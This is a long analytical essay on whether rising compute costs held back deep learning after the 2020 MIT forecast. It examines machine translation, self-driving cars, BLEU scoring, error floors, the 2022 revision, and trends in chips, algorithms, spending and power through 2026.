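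| | General-purpose model | Translation-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | $1 billion | $3 million |
| Total uses | 100 billion | 1 billion |
| Training cost per use | 1 cent | 0.3 cents |
| Extra training cost of offering translation, if the general model already exists | almost nothing | $3 million |

If the general model's training cost is split equally among its uses, translation's share is $10 million, and the general model is the more expensive way to translate. With this split, it would be cheaper only if translation made up less than 0.3% of its uses.

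A company that has already paid for a general model to write programs and answer questions can also use it for translation at almost no extra training cost, while a specialist model would add $3 million. Translation also benefits from a training budget 333 times larger than the specialist model's. A task can therefore keep improving after its own customers can no longer pay for the compute.

A large model costs more to run, which limits the saving. If the difference were a hundredth of a cent per translation, it would use up the $3 million after 30 billion translations. Sharing also does not make the curve less steep. At the exponent of 50 that the MIT group found for English to French, 333 times the compute would raise the best 2020 score from 45.6 BLEU to only about 52, even if all that compute went into translation.

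The argument also requires that one model can do many jobs. Thompson and colleagues doubted this in 2021, using the example of a single system that learned to recognise dogs, cats and cars instead of three separate systems. Besides the 45% drop on objects in unfamiliar poses, they cited work by Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, and others. In that work, performance fell by more than 10% even on new data chosen to resemble the training set.

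Thompson's group was right that a widely reusable system would need an enormous amount of data, but developers managed to get it. Meta trained its language model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. By the time Thompson and colleagues wrote, *The Scaling Hypothesis* had already described GPT-3 translating after seeing a few examples in the user's request, with no special training for the task. Later general-purpose models routinely translate, write programs and answer questions. The group's doubt was therefore mistaken in the case of text. It was based on tests of image classifiers, whose weaknesses were a poor guide to models trained on much of the web.

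The shared-cost argument may not apply to driving. Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told Patel that driving is a special-purpose task that does not simply emerge from training a general model at scale. Patel suggested that general models now provide, at no extra cost, the perception and common sense that driving developers had spent years building. Karpathy was unsure how much of this they provide. If Patel is right, the argument applies to cars as well.

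### Limits other than computing

For translation, the most likely limit besides compute is data. Thompson and colleagues note that the best method used to vary by language, partly according to how much text was available. For Urdu, Arabic and Malay, programs with hand-written rules at first outperformed statistical ones. In Thompson and colleagues' theory, halving the error takes at least four times as many examples, and a small language may not have four times as much text.

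Google Translate's gains in 2020 owed much to better data, which fits this view, though Google's engineers did not present the gains as a reply to the MIT forecast. The limits on data and compute also partly overlap, because a developer can use compute to create some training data by having a translation model produce artificial sentence pairs, as Google did. This works only if the model already has some ability in the language.

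Karpathy attributes the pace of progress in self-driving to the difficulty of making it reliable. He recalled getting a perfect ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014 and thinking the technology was nearly ready. He now calls what followed a "march of nines", in which a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine and each further nine takes the same amount of work. He guessed that Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there. At that rate, going from 90% to 99.999%, or four more nines, would take between seven and ten years.

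This is only a rough guide, because Karpathy was unsure of the count and did not say whether the percentages referred to trips, miles or something else. It still gives much more reason for hope than the MIT trend lines. At the ImageNet exponent of 9, each additional nine would multiply the compute by a billion. If Karpathy is right that the effort per nine is constant, progress on driving will be slow, but costs will not stop it. But he was talking about engineering work in general, some of which may involve training larger models.

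The computer in the car may also limit progress. In the AIhub discussion, Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol said that roboticists could not use the largest models because they try to keep their computing on board the robot. Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) found that scaling was still working, but it also predicted no major progress in self-driving cars, because they would be unable to run the new models and would still need "extreme nines" of safety. Branwen also thought that established companies had too much invested in their existing hardware and software, and that a new company might do better.

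Brooks has made the most precise predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published the earliest dates at which he thought various self-driving services could arrive, and he has reviewed them every year since:

| Service | Earliest date | Brooks's later verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Had not happened by 2024, because remote staff were helping the cars |
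| Similar services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Unlikely to come sooner; Waymo was in five cities at the start of 2026 and had promised five more that year |
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | 2032 | Waymo's San Francisco service looked like this eight years early, but still had human help |

Brooks's verdicts depend on a strict definition of "driverless" that excludes any remote assistance. To a passenger in San Francisco, the 2032 prediction was too pessimistic. But human help costs money, and Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether robotaxis are profitable. He noted that Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger has left open.

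A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how a shortage of human attention can hold back a self-driving service. Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked some streets. A more capable driving model might not have needed confirmation, however.

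Brooks also pointed to capital and permits. Waymo had raised $5.6 billion to expand, while its revenue was running at about $350 million a year. Tesla had announced services in cities including Phoenix and Las Vegas by the end of 2025, but apparently could not get permission to run them. Karpathy added insurance, legal liability and public acceptance, and all five constraints would remain even if computing were free.

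### What is in dispute

The MIT group, the optimists about compute and those who see other limits disagree on three points that the record since 2020 can test:

1. **Whether the trend lines were right.** The MIT forecast requires that error really does fall as slowly with compute as the group estimated. Branwen objected in July 2020, in a comment on the Alignment Forum post *Preprint The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, that the group had ignored controlled experiments on scaling and relied on scattered results from published papers.
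2. **Whether the supply of compute kept up.** Sutton, Branwen and Patterson's team all needed some combination of cheaper chips, better methods and larger budgets to outpace demand. If these grew quickly and translation or driving slowed anyway, the cost of compute was probably not the cause.
3. **What actually limited each task.** The answer need not be the same for both. General-purpose models let translation share in spending on everything else, while a driving model has to fit in the car and meet a much higher standard of reliability. The on-board computer falls between the camps, since it is a computing limit that a larger training budget cannot remove directly.

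## Whether the 2020 trend lines measured progress correctly

Every dollar figure in the MIT projections depends on an exponent that the group fitted to published results, so a mistake in measuring compute or error would affect all the forecasts. The projections are open to doubt on four points: the choice of data, the use of BLEU as an error rate, the assumption that error can fall to zero, and the price put on one translation system. In 2022, Thompson and colleagues released a revision that responds to some of these points and changes several results.

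### Published results or controlled experiments

Branwen complained that the group had relied on scattered published results instead of controlled experiments. In a controlled experiment, researchers train one network design at many sizes and keep everything else as constant as they can, so any difference in error comes mostly from the difference in compute. Published systems also differ in their training data, their tuning and the skill of the people who built them.

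Branwen was right about the omission. The 2020 paper cites neither the scaling experiments that Joel Hestness and colleagues published in 2017 nor OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws for language models. The revision cites both and has a new section comparing its findings with 13 other studies.

Scatter in the data can also distort the exponent. The group drew the line that best predicts error from compute. Noise in the compute figures would make that line flatter than the true relation, and so make the exponent too high. A line that predicts compute from error tends to make the exponent too low. Its exponent equals the first one multiplied by the share of the variation that compute explains. For ImageNet in 2020 that share was 43%, so the exponent would be about 4 instead of 9, and halving the error would take 16 times the compute instead of 512. For English to French the share was 52%, and the exponent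 would be about 26 instead of 50. Neither method gives the correct answer on its own, but the true uncertainty was clearly wider than the group's interval of 7 to 13.9 for ImageNet.

In the revision, Thompson and colleagues replied that controlled experiments also have a weakness, because they cover only the designs the experimenters chose to build. One study looked at particular network architectures, and another at language models trained with a single method of adjusting the parameters. Unlike these studies, a survey of the whole field could capture what other researchers were inventing in the meantime.

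The group acknowledged a puzzle in this reply. If the trend for the whole field includes new inventions as well as larger models, error should fall faster with compute across the field than within any one family of models. Yet two families of image-recognition networks, ResNet and NASNet, seemed to improve faster than the field. Halving the error would take about 40 times the compute at NASNet's exponent of 5.3, but more than 4,000 times at the field's exponent of about 12 in the revised data.

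According to the group, such studies measure "scaling down". If a team perfects a large network and then tests smaller versions that do badly, the line connecting them to the large one is steep, which looks like a strong return on compute. In the group's extreme example, a model becomes useless if its training loses a single operation. That model would appear to scale enormously well, but the result wouldn't show what happens when compute increases.

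The group extended NASNet's trend line to the compute of XCiT-L24, one of the largest vision models. At that point on the line, NASNet would have an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points below the record. Since NASNets were not beating the record, the group concluded that they probably do not scale that well.

The warning about scaling down is sound, but the NASNet example is weak evidence for it. The large NASNet was hypothetical, and the projection extends a straight line well beyond the data, as the group's own forecasts do. The line might also have bent because some of the remaining error came from bad labels, which would affect any model.

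EfficientNet provides better support. Its models performed at or near the best available level for most amounts of compute, so the small versions were not unusually poor. On ImageNet, this controlled experiment with a competitive design gave almost the same exponent as the survey of the field, 12.3 compared with 12.2. The revision has no such check for translation, although other researchers have run scaling experiments on it.

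Controlled experiments are better than surveys for measuring what extra compute does for a given method, but a survey better shows how fast a field has moved. A forecast about rising costs needs both, because it depends on whether methods improve quickly enough to offset the need for compute. Branwen's criticism therefore weakens the 2020 numbers more than the case for surveying the field.

### What an "error rate" of 54.4% meant for translation

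The 54.4% "error rate" for the best French system is 100 minus its BLEU score. This does not mean that more than half of the output was wrong, only that the system often chose different words from the one human translator whose version served as the reference. Other human translators also do this.

Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much human translators differ. They took 500 sentences each from the English-to-French and English-to-German tests that the MIT group later used, and obtained ten new translations of every sentence from ten different people. They then scored the translators against one another. Shen, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *Mixture Models for Diverse Machine Translation*, repeated the calculation with the same translations and got slightly higher scores, perhaps because they prepared the text differently.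 The machine records below come from the MIT group's two lists:

| BLEU score against one human translation | English to French | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Another human, according to Ott and colleagues | 44.8 | 34.0 |
| Another human, according to Shen and colleagues | 46.5 | 35.5 |
| Best machine in the 2020 paper | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| Best machine in the 2022 revision | 46.4 | 35.1 |

By the MIT group's measure, a human translator working into French would have an error rate of 53.5% to 55.2%, about the same as the best machine of 2020. The comparison is approximate because the human scores come from only part of the test. But it suggests that the French record rose by only 0.8 points in two years because the machines' wording already matched a human translation about as closely as another person's would.

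An example from Ott and colleagues shows how a good translation loses points. The English sentence is a question about whether an election should be decided two months after voting stopped. The reference uses the feminine noun "élection", while the machine translation uses "choix", which is masculine and also acceptable. The difference in gender also changes the words for "this" and "it", so several word sequences don't match the reference. Such variety is normal. In the training data, a short sentence about a president cutting off a speaker appears almost 800 times, with 36 different French translations.

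Ott's team also asked three professional translators to compare a machine's output with the reference, without telling them which was which. The French system had a BLEU score of 41.0, or an "error rate" of 59%. The translators preferred the machine's version in 46.4% of cases and the human's in 42.0%, and rated the rest equal. For the German system, which scored 24.8, they preferred the human version 80% of the time. BLEU can therefore reveal a large gap in quality, but it is of little use for judging systems that are already close to human level.

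Small gains near that level may not matter to readers. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reported that an extra stage of training raised the French score from 40.35 to 41.16 but barely changed people's ratings of the translations. On the MIT trend line, a gain of that size would take twice the compute.

The score also depends on the number of reference translations. One French system in Ott's study scored 41.6 against a single reference and 81.5 against ten, so its "error rate" fell from 58.4% to 18.5% without any change to its output.

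The MIT group's 30% error target means a BLEU score of 70, and its 10% target means a score of 90. To score 70 with one reference, a system would have to match a particular translator's wording far more closely than another professional does, which would be easiest if it had seen the reference beforehand. A score of 90 is even harder to reach. Even when Shen and colleagues scored each human translator against nine references, the average was only 76.9 for French and 69.6 for German. Their standard machine system scored 79.8 and 69.9 by the same method, so in French it had already passed the 30% target by 2019.

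The projected quadrillion dollars is therefore the cost of guessing one translator's wording, and is almost no guide to the cost of a good translation. In both versions of the paper, Thompson and colleagues said about this problem only that even a human might not reach a perfect score. In the revision, they also said that they limited their analysis to benchmarks with exact right and wrong answers, but they still collected results for translation, which does not meet that condition.

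### Error that compute cannot remove

The trouble with BLEU is one case of a wider problem. The group's power law assumes that error keeps falling towards zero as compute grows. An invented example shows what happens when part of the error is irreducible. Suppose that a system's true error, in percent, is

error = 50 + 20 × C^(−0.25)

where C is compute in some convenient unit. The 50 is a floor, and only the second term shrinks. Each row of the table uses 16 times as much compute as the one before. The last column gives the exponent that a researcher would get by drawing a straight line on logarithmic scales from the previous row.

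| Compute C | Total error | Reducible part | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 60% | 10 | |
| 256 | 55% | 5 | 32 |
| 4,096 | 52.5% | 2.5 | 60 |
| 65,536 | 51.25% | 1.25 | 115 |

The reducible part of the error halves at every step, so its exponent is 4 throughout. But a researcher who sees only the first two rows would get an exponent of about 32, and the figure keeps rising as the error nears the floor. The apparent exponent at any point is the true exponent times the ratio of total error to reducible error. If nine-tenths of the error is irreducible, the apparent exponent is ten times the true one.

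A straight line through the first two rows predicts that the error will reach 30% with about 240 million times more compute. With that much compute the true error would be 50.04%, and no amount would bring it to 30%. The line also predicts that going from 55% to 52.5% will take 4.4 times the compute, when it really takes 16 times. Leaving out the floor therefore exaggerates how hard it is to remove the errors that compute can remove, and underestimates the compute needed to improve the benchmark score.

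An error floor could easily have inflated the exponent for French translation. If the floor were 50%, only 4.4 points of the best system's 54.4% error would be reducible. An apparent exponent of 50 would then correspond to a true exponent of about 4, the theoretical minimum the group had derived. The 50% floor is only a guess, but the group could not have ruled it out from its 13 French systems.

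In the revision, Thompson and colleagues kept the same formula and did not discuss irreducible error. They tested other curves, including an exponential one, but these have no floor either. They could fairly argue that a dozen scattered results are too few to estimate a floor as well as a slope, but that is a good reason to use controlled experiments, where the flattening is easier to see. The scaling law that Thompson used with Gundlach and Lynch in 2025 does include an irreducible term.

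### The cost of the Evolved Transformer

In 2020, Thompson and colleagues gave the Evolved Transformer as an extreme example of expense, saying it used more than 2 million GPU hours (hours of work by a single graphics processor) and cost millions of dollars. Emma Strubell and colleagues had already cited Google's automated search for this design as an example of how expensive language systems are.

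In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson's team corrected Strubell's estimate. The energy figure was 18.7 times too high for an average organisation, and the emissions figure was 88 times too high for an energy-efficient one such as Google. The team traced the error to an assumption about the search.

*Primer* (2021), which describes a later search for a better transformer, quotes corrected figures for the search that produced the Evolved Transformer. That earlier search took 1,360 days on Google's TPUv2 chips and emitted 3.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The time is about 33,000 hours, roughly a sixtieth of the number in the MIT paper, though hours on different kinds of chip are not directly comparable. The later search took slightly less time, 1,146 days, and found a much better design. Patterson and colleagues put the Evolved Transformer's speedup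 over the original transformer at only about 1.3 times, against Primer's 4.2.

Thompson and colleagues kept both the 2 million hours and the millions of dollars in their revision and added a footnote. They wrote that some people had argued search costs should not count as training costs because the search makes the finished model cheaper to use. They agreed that it does, but held that the search is still part of the initial cost of training.

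The footnote fairly defends counting the search, at least for the company that ran it, but it does not address the correction to the amount. Google also published the resulting design, so other developers could use it without repeating the search. A team that designs a network by hand usually trains many versions that it later discards. Counting failed attempts for one system but not for the others makes their computing demands hard to compare.

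The dispute does not affect the ImageNet exponent. It could affect the translation trend, which was based on only 13 systems. If the data included the Evolved Transformer at 60 times its real compute, that one point would have flattened the line and raised the exponent.

### What changed in the 2022 revision

With about 44% more papers to draw on, Thompson and colleagues arrived at quite different exponents:

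| Task and measure of compute | Exponent in 2020 | Exponent in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, operations in the network | 9 | 12.1 |
| ImageNet, hardware burden | about 14 | 10.8 |
| Object detection, hardware burden | about 50 | 16 |
| Question answering, hardware burden | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| Named-entity recognition, hardware burden | about 50 | 37 |
| English-to-French translation, hardware burden | about 50 | no reliable estimate |

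Some of the changes come from different measurements. For example, the first ImageNet figure for 2020 counts the operations in one pass through the network, while the 2022 figure counts the operations in all of training. For question answering, the group switched to a stricter score that requires an exact match.

The ImageNet result became more reliable. Compute explained 71% of the variation in error, up from 43%, and the 95% confidence interval for the exponent narrowed to 10.6–14.1. The exponent was nearly the same, 11.9, for the 10% most efficient models, so the result did not depend on including less efficient ones.

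Adding a time trend to account for better methods raised the exponent from 12.1 to 15.5, a larger change than in 2020. This means that part of the apparent benefit of compute had come from better methods. The estimated pace at which methods improved stayed the same.

For translation, the group still saw a correlation between compute and performance, but neither the 14 French systems with usable data nor the 12 German ones varied enough in compute to give a reliable slope. The revision therefore gives no exponent for translation and omits translation from its table of projected costs. The translation forecast that WIRED reported may still be right, but it no longer has a trend line to support it.

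For object detection, the task closest to driving, the group projected in 2020 that reaching an error of 30% would cost a quadrillion dollars. The revision puts the cost at about $1 million. Between the two estimates, the best error fell from 46.7% to 38.7%, which should have taken about 12,000 times the compute at an exponent of 50. Yet the revised trend line gives the 2022 record about 10^22 FLOP, less than the 10^23 that the original line gave the 2020 record. These are fitted values rounded to powers of ten, so they don't measure the two systems' compute exactly, but a 12,000-fold increase would still be visible.

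Better methods may explain some of the difference, and the MIT group had said the field would need them. But the 2020 curve for object detection was still a very poor guide. By the group's own figures two years later, its projected cost was a billion times too high.

The estimated cost of reaching a 5% error rate on ImageNet fell less, from $100 billion to about $1 billion. The group now estimated that it would take 567 times more compute, down from 100,000 times. Most of the drop in compute came from a better starting point, since the record error rate had fallen from 11.5% to 9.0%. Even with the old exponent of 14, the remaining improvement would have taken only about 3,700 times the compute. The lower exponent of 10.8 accounts for the rest.

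In the revision, Thompson and colleagues still concluded that the growing need for compute would soon hold back a range of applications. But they excluded generative language models such as GPT-3, so their revised exponents do not cover the general-purpose models that have since learned to translate.

### The ImageNet forecast for 2025

The group forecast an error of 5% for 2025, down from 11.5% in 2020. At a steady rate of decline, the error would have been about 8.2% in 2022. The best system in the revision, CoCa, reached 9.0% in May of that year, so accuracy was already somewhat behind the forecast when the group's data ended, three years before the target date.

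The forecast was also about cost, and the later history of ImageNet is not a good test of that part. The companies that went on to spend about $1 billion on language models could have afforded a run aimed at 5% error at the revised price, which was about the same, but they had little reason to spend the money on an image classifier. CoCa was a general model of images and text, and leading developers have since competed mainly on harder tests of reasoning and of understanding text and images together. A slower decline in ImageNet error could simply reflect this loss of interest.

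The labels also complicate the measurement. Paid workers recruited online labelled the photographs, and some of their labels are wrong. Others are debatable, because a photograph can show several objects but has only one official label. In Thompson and colleagues' 2020 data, NoisyStudent's first guess matched the official label for 88.4% of photographs, and its first five guesses included it for 98.7%. Almost nine-tenths of its errors were therefore near misses. In some, it confused similar categories, which a better model could avoid, and others probably came from the labels.

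Even a modest number of bad labels would greatly change the estimate of the compute needed. Suppose they account for four percentage points of error. Going from 9% to 5% then means cutting the reducible error from five points to one. If the apparent exponent at 9% is 12, the true exponent for reducible error is about 6.7, and the fivefold cut takes about 46,000 times the compute, compared with about 1,200 times under a plain power law with an exponent of 12. An ImageNet error that stayed above 5% would therefore be weak evidence that computing demands had slowed progress in recognising objects. It would be even weaker evidence for driving, where a car's cameras see the same pedestrian in many successive frames and the official label of a photograph does not matter.

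## Whether efficiency and spending have kept up with demand

The 2020 forecast assumed that developers would run short of affordable compute before better methods or chips could make up for the shortage. By late 2026, that had not happened for the field as a whole. The compute used for leading models grew enormously, mainly because companies spent far more on it. Better chips and algorithms also helped, although much of the gain from algorithms seems to have depended on that spending.

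### Training compute and its cost

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. This is slower than the tenfold a year that the MIT group reported for 2012 to 2019, but the growth started from a much higher level.

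Training costs have risen about 3.5 times a year. Epoch AI also gives a lower rate of 2.4 times, from a dataset of large models going back to 2016. The higher rate fits the growth in compute better, since chips have delivered about 1.5 times as much performance per dollar each year, and 3.5 × 1.5 is a little over 5. Four models from the dataset illustrate the increase:

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost (2023 dollars) |
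|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | $2 million |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | $50 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | $500 million |

Epoch counts only the share of a computing cluster's cost that falls within the training period, which probably explains why its figure for GPT-3 is lower than the $4 million or more in earlier accounts. A developer still has to buy or rent the whole cluster. Epoch's figures cover hardware and energy but not staff. Grok 4 is the largest training run on public record, but companies disclose little about their newest models, so the trend since early 2025 is less certain.

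### Chips

Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year after inflation, according to Epoch AI, which compared the specifications, prices and sales of 24 chips. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures use each chip's peak speed, and real programs often run well below it.

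A gain of 49% a year means doubling every 1.7 years, slightly faster than the two years of Moore's law. But when compute grows fivefold a year, the bill still more than triples each year. Thompson was therefore right that chips alone could not keep up with demand.

Performance per watt has improved more slowly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres and estimates their computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip. Dividing the two gives a rough trend:

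| End of year | Power capacity | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 100,000 | 500 |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 400,000 | about 670 |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.7 million | about 890 |

This is an increase of about a third a year. The rounding of the first figure makes it imprecise, and Epoch had to assume which chips OpenAI was using.

The world's supply of AI chips is also growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about six in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of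 chips.

Raw chip speed understates the gain for some uses. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a user's behalf, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' basic computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Algorithms

Researchers usually infer algorithmic efficiency from how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at image recognition fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. It also cited an earlier survey of chess, Go, physics simulation and other fields, in which gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware.

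Estimates for language models are higher. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues, including Thompson, estimated from hundreds of published models that efficiency had improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8 times a year. Such gains would largely meet the condition in the 2020 paper if developers of any size could obtain them.

Thompson's own group then tested where the gains came from. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, they made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the standard type of network for language before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would give a factor of 21.7, so the improvements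 partly overlapped. Even with generous estimates for changes they had not tested, such as better data, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain at this scale.

They found most of the missing gain by training both types of network at several sizes. The transformer improved faster as compute grew, so its advantage over the LSTM widened. Suppose, for example, that two designs perform equally well at a small scale, and that halving the reducible error takes 1,000 times the compute with the old design but only 100 times with the new one. With 100 times the compute, the new design matches what the old one achieves with 1,000 times, so it is ten times as efficient. With 10,000 times the compute, it matches what the old one achieves with a million times, so it is 100 times as efficient. The measured efficiency gain grows tenfold between these two scales without any new invention.

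Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the amount of compute used for leading models in 2023 and arrived at a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Moving from LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| Dividing compute better between a larger network and more training text | 3.7 |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |

The first two depend on scale and account for 88% of the gain, measured logarithmically. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards, the total gain might be only 20-fold, compared with the 32-fold gain Moore's law would deliver in ten years.

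The experiments used networks of at most 29 million parameters, and the 2023 level is more than a million times the compute at which the fitted curves begin, so a small error in the LSTM's curve would greatly change the 352 figure. Few researchers have tried to train LSTMs well at large scale, and better settings might narrow the gap. The exact numbers are doubtful, but the experiments give good reason to think that large developers gain more from new algorithms than small ones do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also warns that limits on compute could slow the discovery of better methods, because an important method may look unremarkable in a small test.

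*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large scales. In the extreme case it models, better algorithms stop helping once they outpace the available compute, and further gains require more compute.

Other estimates vary widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts the gain at about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times, based on a 2024 study. In a February 2026 review, Epoch AI concluded that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, perhaps tenfold or more. It also found that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten, and suggested that most of the gain may come from better training data.

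### How much came from money, chips and algorithms

The growth between GPT-3 and Grok 4, just over five years apart, can be split into spending, compute per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. Compute rose about 1,600-fold and cost rose 250-fold, so each dollar bought about 6.5 times as much compute. For algorithms, the table uses the annual gain of 2.1 times from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, on the assumption that it continued after 2023. Multiplying compute by the algorithmic gain gives effective compute, the amount a developer would have needed to match Grok 4 with the methods of 2020.

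| Source of growth | Whole period | Per year | Share of growth (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More money | 250 times | 2.9 times | 49% |
| More compute per dollar, mainly from better chips | 6.5 times | 1.4 times | 17% |
| Better algorithms | 45 times | 2.1 times | 34% |
| Effective compute | about 72,000 times | 8.9 times | 100% |

The algorithmic rate of 2.1 times a year, or 9.3-fold over three years, is almost the same as the one Thompson and colleagues found for image recognition in 2020 and again in 2022. They estimated that three years of better methods were worth a tenfold increase in compute. On this evidence, algorithmic progress has not sped up to offset rising costs. Algorithms' share of the growth has risen from about a quarter in the MIT group's data to a third, because compute has grown more slowly than it did before 2020.

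The split depends heavily on the algorithmic estimate. If algorithmic efficiency improved 1.6-fold a year, it would account for about a quarter of the growth, and if it improved tenfold a year, about three-fifths. The cost of the largest runs rose 250-fold whichever estimate is right. Efficiency alone did not keep up with the demand for compute, and leading models kept growing at this pace because developers also spent much more.

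### The price of using a finished model

Using a model of a given ability has become much cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), from Thompson's group, measured the change using prices from April 2024 to late 2025. It calculated the cost of running each model on a whole set of test questions, then estimated how fast that cost fell among models with similar scores. For the best-value models, the cost fell by a factor of five to ten a year on tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was similar, but it came from so few models that the data were also consistent with no progress.

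Epoch AI gives a much wider range, from a factor of 9 to a factor of 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. Thompson's group attributes its lower figures partly to counting the cost of a whole test instead of the price per token. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, may cost little per token but produce many more tokens.

To separate technical progress from competition, the group looked at open-weight models. Any company can download and run these, so sellers have little room for a large markup. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the group attributed a threefold annual fall in price to better algorithms.

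The price of the highest-scoring group of models on the science test fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest-scoring group. Yet the average cost of running the tests stayed level or rose, because newer models were larger and did more reasoning. Some cost thousands of dollars to test on software engineering. The savings therefore go mainly to people who are satisfied with an existing level of ability, while those who always want the best model pay about as much as before, or more. The forecast for translation depends heavily on which of these groups its customers belong to.

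### How the cost forecasts turned out

Lohn and Musser were right that compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months. Since 2020, it has doubled about every 5.2 months. If the earlier trend had continued, the largest training run in July 2025 would have used almost 1,000 times as much compute as Grok 4. The trend also implied that the largest run would cost $13.25 billion by May 2023, two months after the release of GPT-4, which cost about $40 million to train.

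Growth was still very fast, though slower than before. Engineers have since made great progress on connecting processors, the obstacle that Lohn and Musser stressed. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre in August 2024 had the computing power of 80,000 H100 chips. By November 2026, the largest had the power of 1.5 million. Lohn and Musser also expected progress to come increasingly from algorithms, which is consistent with the modest rise in the algorithmic share.

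Thompson warned in 2020 that training costs would reach hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. This was a good forecast, since GPT-3 had cost a few million dollars and Grok 4 cost about $500 million five years later. If costs kept multiplying by 2.4 to 3.5 each year, the largest training run cost more than $1 billion by the middle of 2026.

He and his colleagues wrongly expected such costs to push the field towards cheaper methods or a standstill. Instead, revenue grew enough for some developers to keep paying. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. By May 2026 its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, roughly five times the level at the start of the year.

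However, the costs have concentrated computing capacity in a few large companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If the largest developers also gain most from new algorithms, smaller laboratories fall behind in both computing capacity and efficiency.

### Chip supply, power and finance

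By 2026 there were signs of a computing shortage. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% that year by May. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported an informal estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the biggest cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year. The MIT group had worried about a different problem, that deep learning would cost more than it was worth.

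Leading laboratories have so far expanded their computing power faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year and the world's total about threefold. At those rates, two companies starting with a 20% share would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

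After that, they could grow no faster than the total. For growth to stay at fourfold a year, the whole industry would have to more than double its investment annually from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, even with better chips. You thought this possible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. On its own dashboard, however, Epoch says current trends seem set to continue through 2030.

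Training time may reach a limit sooner. The largest runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not economically worthwhile, and that developers will reach that length around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029). Developers could compensate by using more chips at once, but that would add to the pressure on supply.

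More chips also need more electricity. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI expects to expand from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to at least ten in 2027. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates its upfront cost at $38 billion. Land is easy to find, but sites with a large power connection and permits are scarce. Power therefore limits how fast companies can expand, though it has not yet stopped them.

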